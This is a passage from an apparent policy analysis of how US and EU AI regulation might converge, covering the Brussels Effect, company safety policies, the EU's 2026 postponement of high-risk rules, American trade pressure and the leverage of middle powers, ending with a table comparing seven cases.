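Neither the United States nor the EU appears to have borrowed anything in return. The EU passed its AI Act before South Korea or Japan had a law to copy, and its 2026 amendments include none of the distinctively Korean provisions, such as the preference in public purchasing. California adopted the 10^26 threshold before South Korea issued the decree that contains it. The US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration treats the Korean law as a compliance matter, summarising for American companies what they will have to do. South Korea made its own law easier to reconcile with both foreign systems, which may help companies in South Korea but leaves US and EU rules as far apart as before.

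### Company policies and the Brussels Effect

Companies are a more likely source of convergence. A developer that sells the same model in California and Spain has reason to follow one safety policy in both places. The drafters in Brussels and Sacramento also both built on policies that leading developers already had. This explains much of the resemblance between the two regimes without any government acting as a go-between, but it does not explain the burst of new safety policies that followed the Seoul summit.

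European law may have had the same effect. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who named the Brussels Effect, distinguishes between companies that follow EU rules worldwide and foreign governments that copy them. South Korea's high-impact rules are a partial example of copying. Among American governments, California is the most likely to have copied the EU, since its law shares several requirements with the EU's. However, California legislators had begun work on a similar bill before the AI Act was final, so the idea did not depend on the European example.

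Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, contrasts the Brussels Effect with "experimentalist governance", in which the AI Act is one approach among several and regulators in different places learn from each other. This would leave more room for a broker, who could carry lessons in both directions, though the lessons that can be traced so far have come mostly from the United States.

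### Can companies split compliance by market?

The Brussels Effect on companies depends on a condition that Bradford calls non-divisibility, which means that a company finds it cheaper or easier to follow one standard everywhere than to treat each market differently. Whether AI meets this condition is disputed.

Christoph, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, thinks the EU's AI rules mostly do not change what companies do elsewhere, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork. The EU's data protection law, by contrast, led companies to rebuild the systems that collected, stored and processed personal data. Once they had paid for that, they had no economic reason to keep a weaker system running elsewhere. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because reducing their risks may mean changing the model itself, but only if the EU specifies its requirements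 early enough.

Iradukunda, also cited in the study, holds that the safety measures in the EU's Code apply to the model as a whole, so a signatory could avoid them outside the EU only by customising its model for each market. Because that would be costly, the Code becomes a worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, doubts that foreign rules can restrain American developers for long, but he agrees that developing wholly separate products is infeasible.

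Both sides can be right, because they have different duties in mind. Suppose a developer runs a test the Code requires and finds its model gives dangerous help with a pathogen. If it retrains the model to refuse, users in Texas get the safer version along with users in Spain. The report on the test, however, goes only to the AI Office in Brussels. Filters that run outside the model fall in between, since a company could switch them off for one region if it were willing to defend the decision.

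Separating users can be hard. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a case from June 2026, when an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Separating users by country is easier than by nationality, and a developer can also keep a product out of Europe altogether, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024.

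European rules are therefore most likely to spread through testing and changes to the model, and least likely through reporting and disclosure. That would make company practices more alike while leaving the laws different.

### American pressure and European second thoughts

The largest recent change in binding law brought the EU somewhat closer to the United States. In July 2026, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. American trade pressure and Europe's own economic worries could each explain the delay.

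The United States put open pressure on the European Union. In August 2025 the two sides committed in a joint trade statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". A few days later President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or rules that he considered discriminatory. In November Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, went to Brussels and linked lower tariffs on steel and aluminium to changes in European digital rules. The European Commission had proposed the postponement five days before his visit, though European officials had known about the American complaints for months.

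The content of the amendments is harder to reconcile with a decisive American role. The high-risk rules apply to employers, banks and manufacturers, many of them European. If Washington had dictated the terms, it would probably have targeted the duties on general-purpose AI (GPAI), which the EU left on schedule.

One smaller amendment does suit some American developers. Schwab and colleagues report that the EU removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity, on the grounds that codes "have limited legal effect". The Commission might have used that power to extend the GPAI Code to companies that had refused to sign it, such as Meta. The legal reason may be genuine, but the amendment also removes that risk for those companies.

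Europeans had doubts about the AI Act before the second Trump administration, as resistance from France, Germany and Italy showed in 2023. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report to the Commission that regulation was holding back European technology companies.

The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* lists 19 "AI Factories" and five larger "AI Gigafactories" among the computing projects the EU has announced. On 30 July 2026, three days after the amendments took effect, the Commission invited bids for up to seven gigafactories with up to €10 billion of public money, according to Brookings. A government trying to build an industry has its own reasons to delay costly rules, and the European technical standards were late in any case.

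Late standards and concerns about competitiveness are thus more likely causes of the postponement than American pressure, which probably just made it easier to justify. The pressure may have more effect on enforcement, where it is harder to detect. If the AI Office decides not to fine an American developer because it fears new tariffs, it is unlikely to say so publicly. Four months of enforcement without a known fine is too short to tell whether the office fears tariffs or is simply being cautious.

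No middle power had a visible part in any of this.

### How much leverage a middle power has

Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, is not surprised by this. He writes that "the heyday of governing the US from outside its borders is over." In his account, the EU's data protection law succeeded abroad because mid-level officials settled its details before leading politicians paid attention. AI, by contrast, has been a matter of national strategy from early on, and the American government watches closely for foreign rules that bind its companies. If the Code became burdensome, a developer could ask the administration for help, and European governments would have to fear retaliation. He expects a Democratic president to be unenthusiastic about European rules too.

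He also thinks such efforts backfire, because American opponents can dismiss a safety measure as "European-style". If he is right, a proposal that a broker such as a British minister brings from Brussels may fare worse in Washington than the same proposal from a senator in California.

The columnist Gideon Rachman is similarly pessimistic. His Straits Times article *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) starts from a summit of the American, Chinese and Russian presidents in Shenzhen. Its opening summary describes smaller nations as "already dangerously dependent" and says American and Chinese dominance of AI will make their problems worse.

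The events of June 2026 support both writers. Anthropic had extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the American government told the company to cut off all foreign access (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). It later lifted the restriction, but the partners had no say in either decision.

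Sceptics and optimists disagree mainly about what these governments should do next. Leicht wants them to protect themselves against misuse and prepare their economies. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies. Leicht has also proposed that allied democracies build a frontier model together. In a podcast written up by Tom Reed, Leicht estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years and admits that it would be exposed to American coercion.

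Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the same think tank, see more leverage for middle powers than Leicht does. They argue that a middle power's best strategy depends on how fast AI advances and how far the best models stay ahead of cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, Washington has the motive and the means to restrict access. A country's best protection may then be to supply something that American companies cannot do without.

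Brookings agrees that the dependence is mutual. American companies need European lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, Korean memory and Japanese materials. But it warns against using these supplies as leverage, because that would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea commit to buying AI from each other for hospitals, power grids and other critical systems. It also notes that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave, which counts against the most sweeping version of Leicht's argument. Still, it argues that regulation without independent capability is only a way of managing dependence.

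Even this limited plan could meet American resistance. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August 2026. The letter concerns Pax Silica, the American-led technology grouping that includes Japan, South Korea and the EU. It would bar governments from combining membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department had sent it. The immediate target was a Chinese organisation, but the wording is broad enough to cover a coalition of middle powers.

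Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) accepts that dependence on American and Chinese technology is unavoidable and offers four ways to manage it: specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing resources with other countries, and hedging between suppliers. Each could help a government keep its access to AI, but alignment could make it a less credible broker in Brussels, and hedging could do the same in Washington.

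The optimists therefore answer only part of the sceptical case. They explain how a country might keep its supply of models, but not how it could use the same leverage to make Washington accept a European rule on incident reporting. A government that needs its leverage to keep that supply will probably not use it in someone else's regulatory dispute.

Leverage matters less for some kinds of brokerage. Testers in several countries adopted Britain's Inspect software because it was useful, and Singapore did not need leverage to match its checklist to NIST's framework. A broker's dependence on a powerful government is a much greater obstacle to mediation, where the broker has to ask that government to give something up.

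Leicht's main prediction is also unresolved. The AI Office gained its power to fine developers of GPAI models seven months after he wrote. If it imposes a substantial fine on an American developer and keeps it in place despite pressure from Washington, he will have been too pessimistic about Europe. That would not be evidence that middle powers succeeded as brokers, because the EU would have acted through its own law and market.

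### The seven cases compared

For each case, the table shows the role that middle powers played and any convergence that followed between the United States and the EU. The last column gives the most likely alternative explanation for the result or, where nothing has changed yet, for any change that may follow.

| Case | Role of the middle powers | Level of convergence | Strongest rival cause |
|---|---|---|---|
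| Bletchley and Seoul summits | Britain and South Korea convened governments and set companies a deadline | Company practice, some vocabulary and a modest effect on the EU Code | Developers' existing safety policies |
| Hiroshima AI Process | Japan chaired the talks and kept the process going | Vocabulary and a little company practice | An existing American and European plan for a joint code |
| Council of Europe treaty | A Swiss chair prepared drafts; Britain, Canada and Japan backed the American position | Vocabulary | Direct bargaining between the United States and the EU |
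| Evaluation agreements | Britain supplied software and coordinated the Network; Singapore led tests | Testing methods | Researchers who copy each other's published methods |
| Singapore's crosswalks | Singapore translated between frameworks | None traced between the two blocs | The ISO standard and companies' wish for one process |
| Paris and New Delhi summits | France and India convened governments | None beyond signatures on a general text in New Delhi | The omission from the New Delhi text of most of what Washington had opposed |
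| Appeals and plans of 2026 | Finland and Norway gathered a coalition; Britain offered to mediate | None by early December 2026 | Serious AI incidents and the change of control in Congress |
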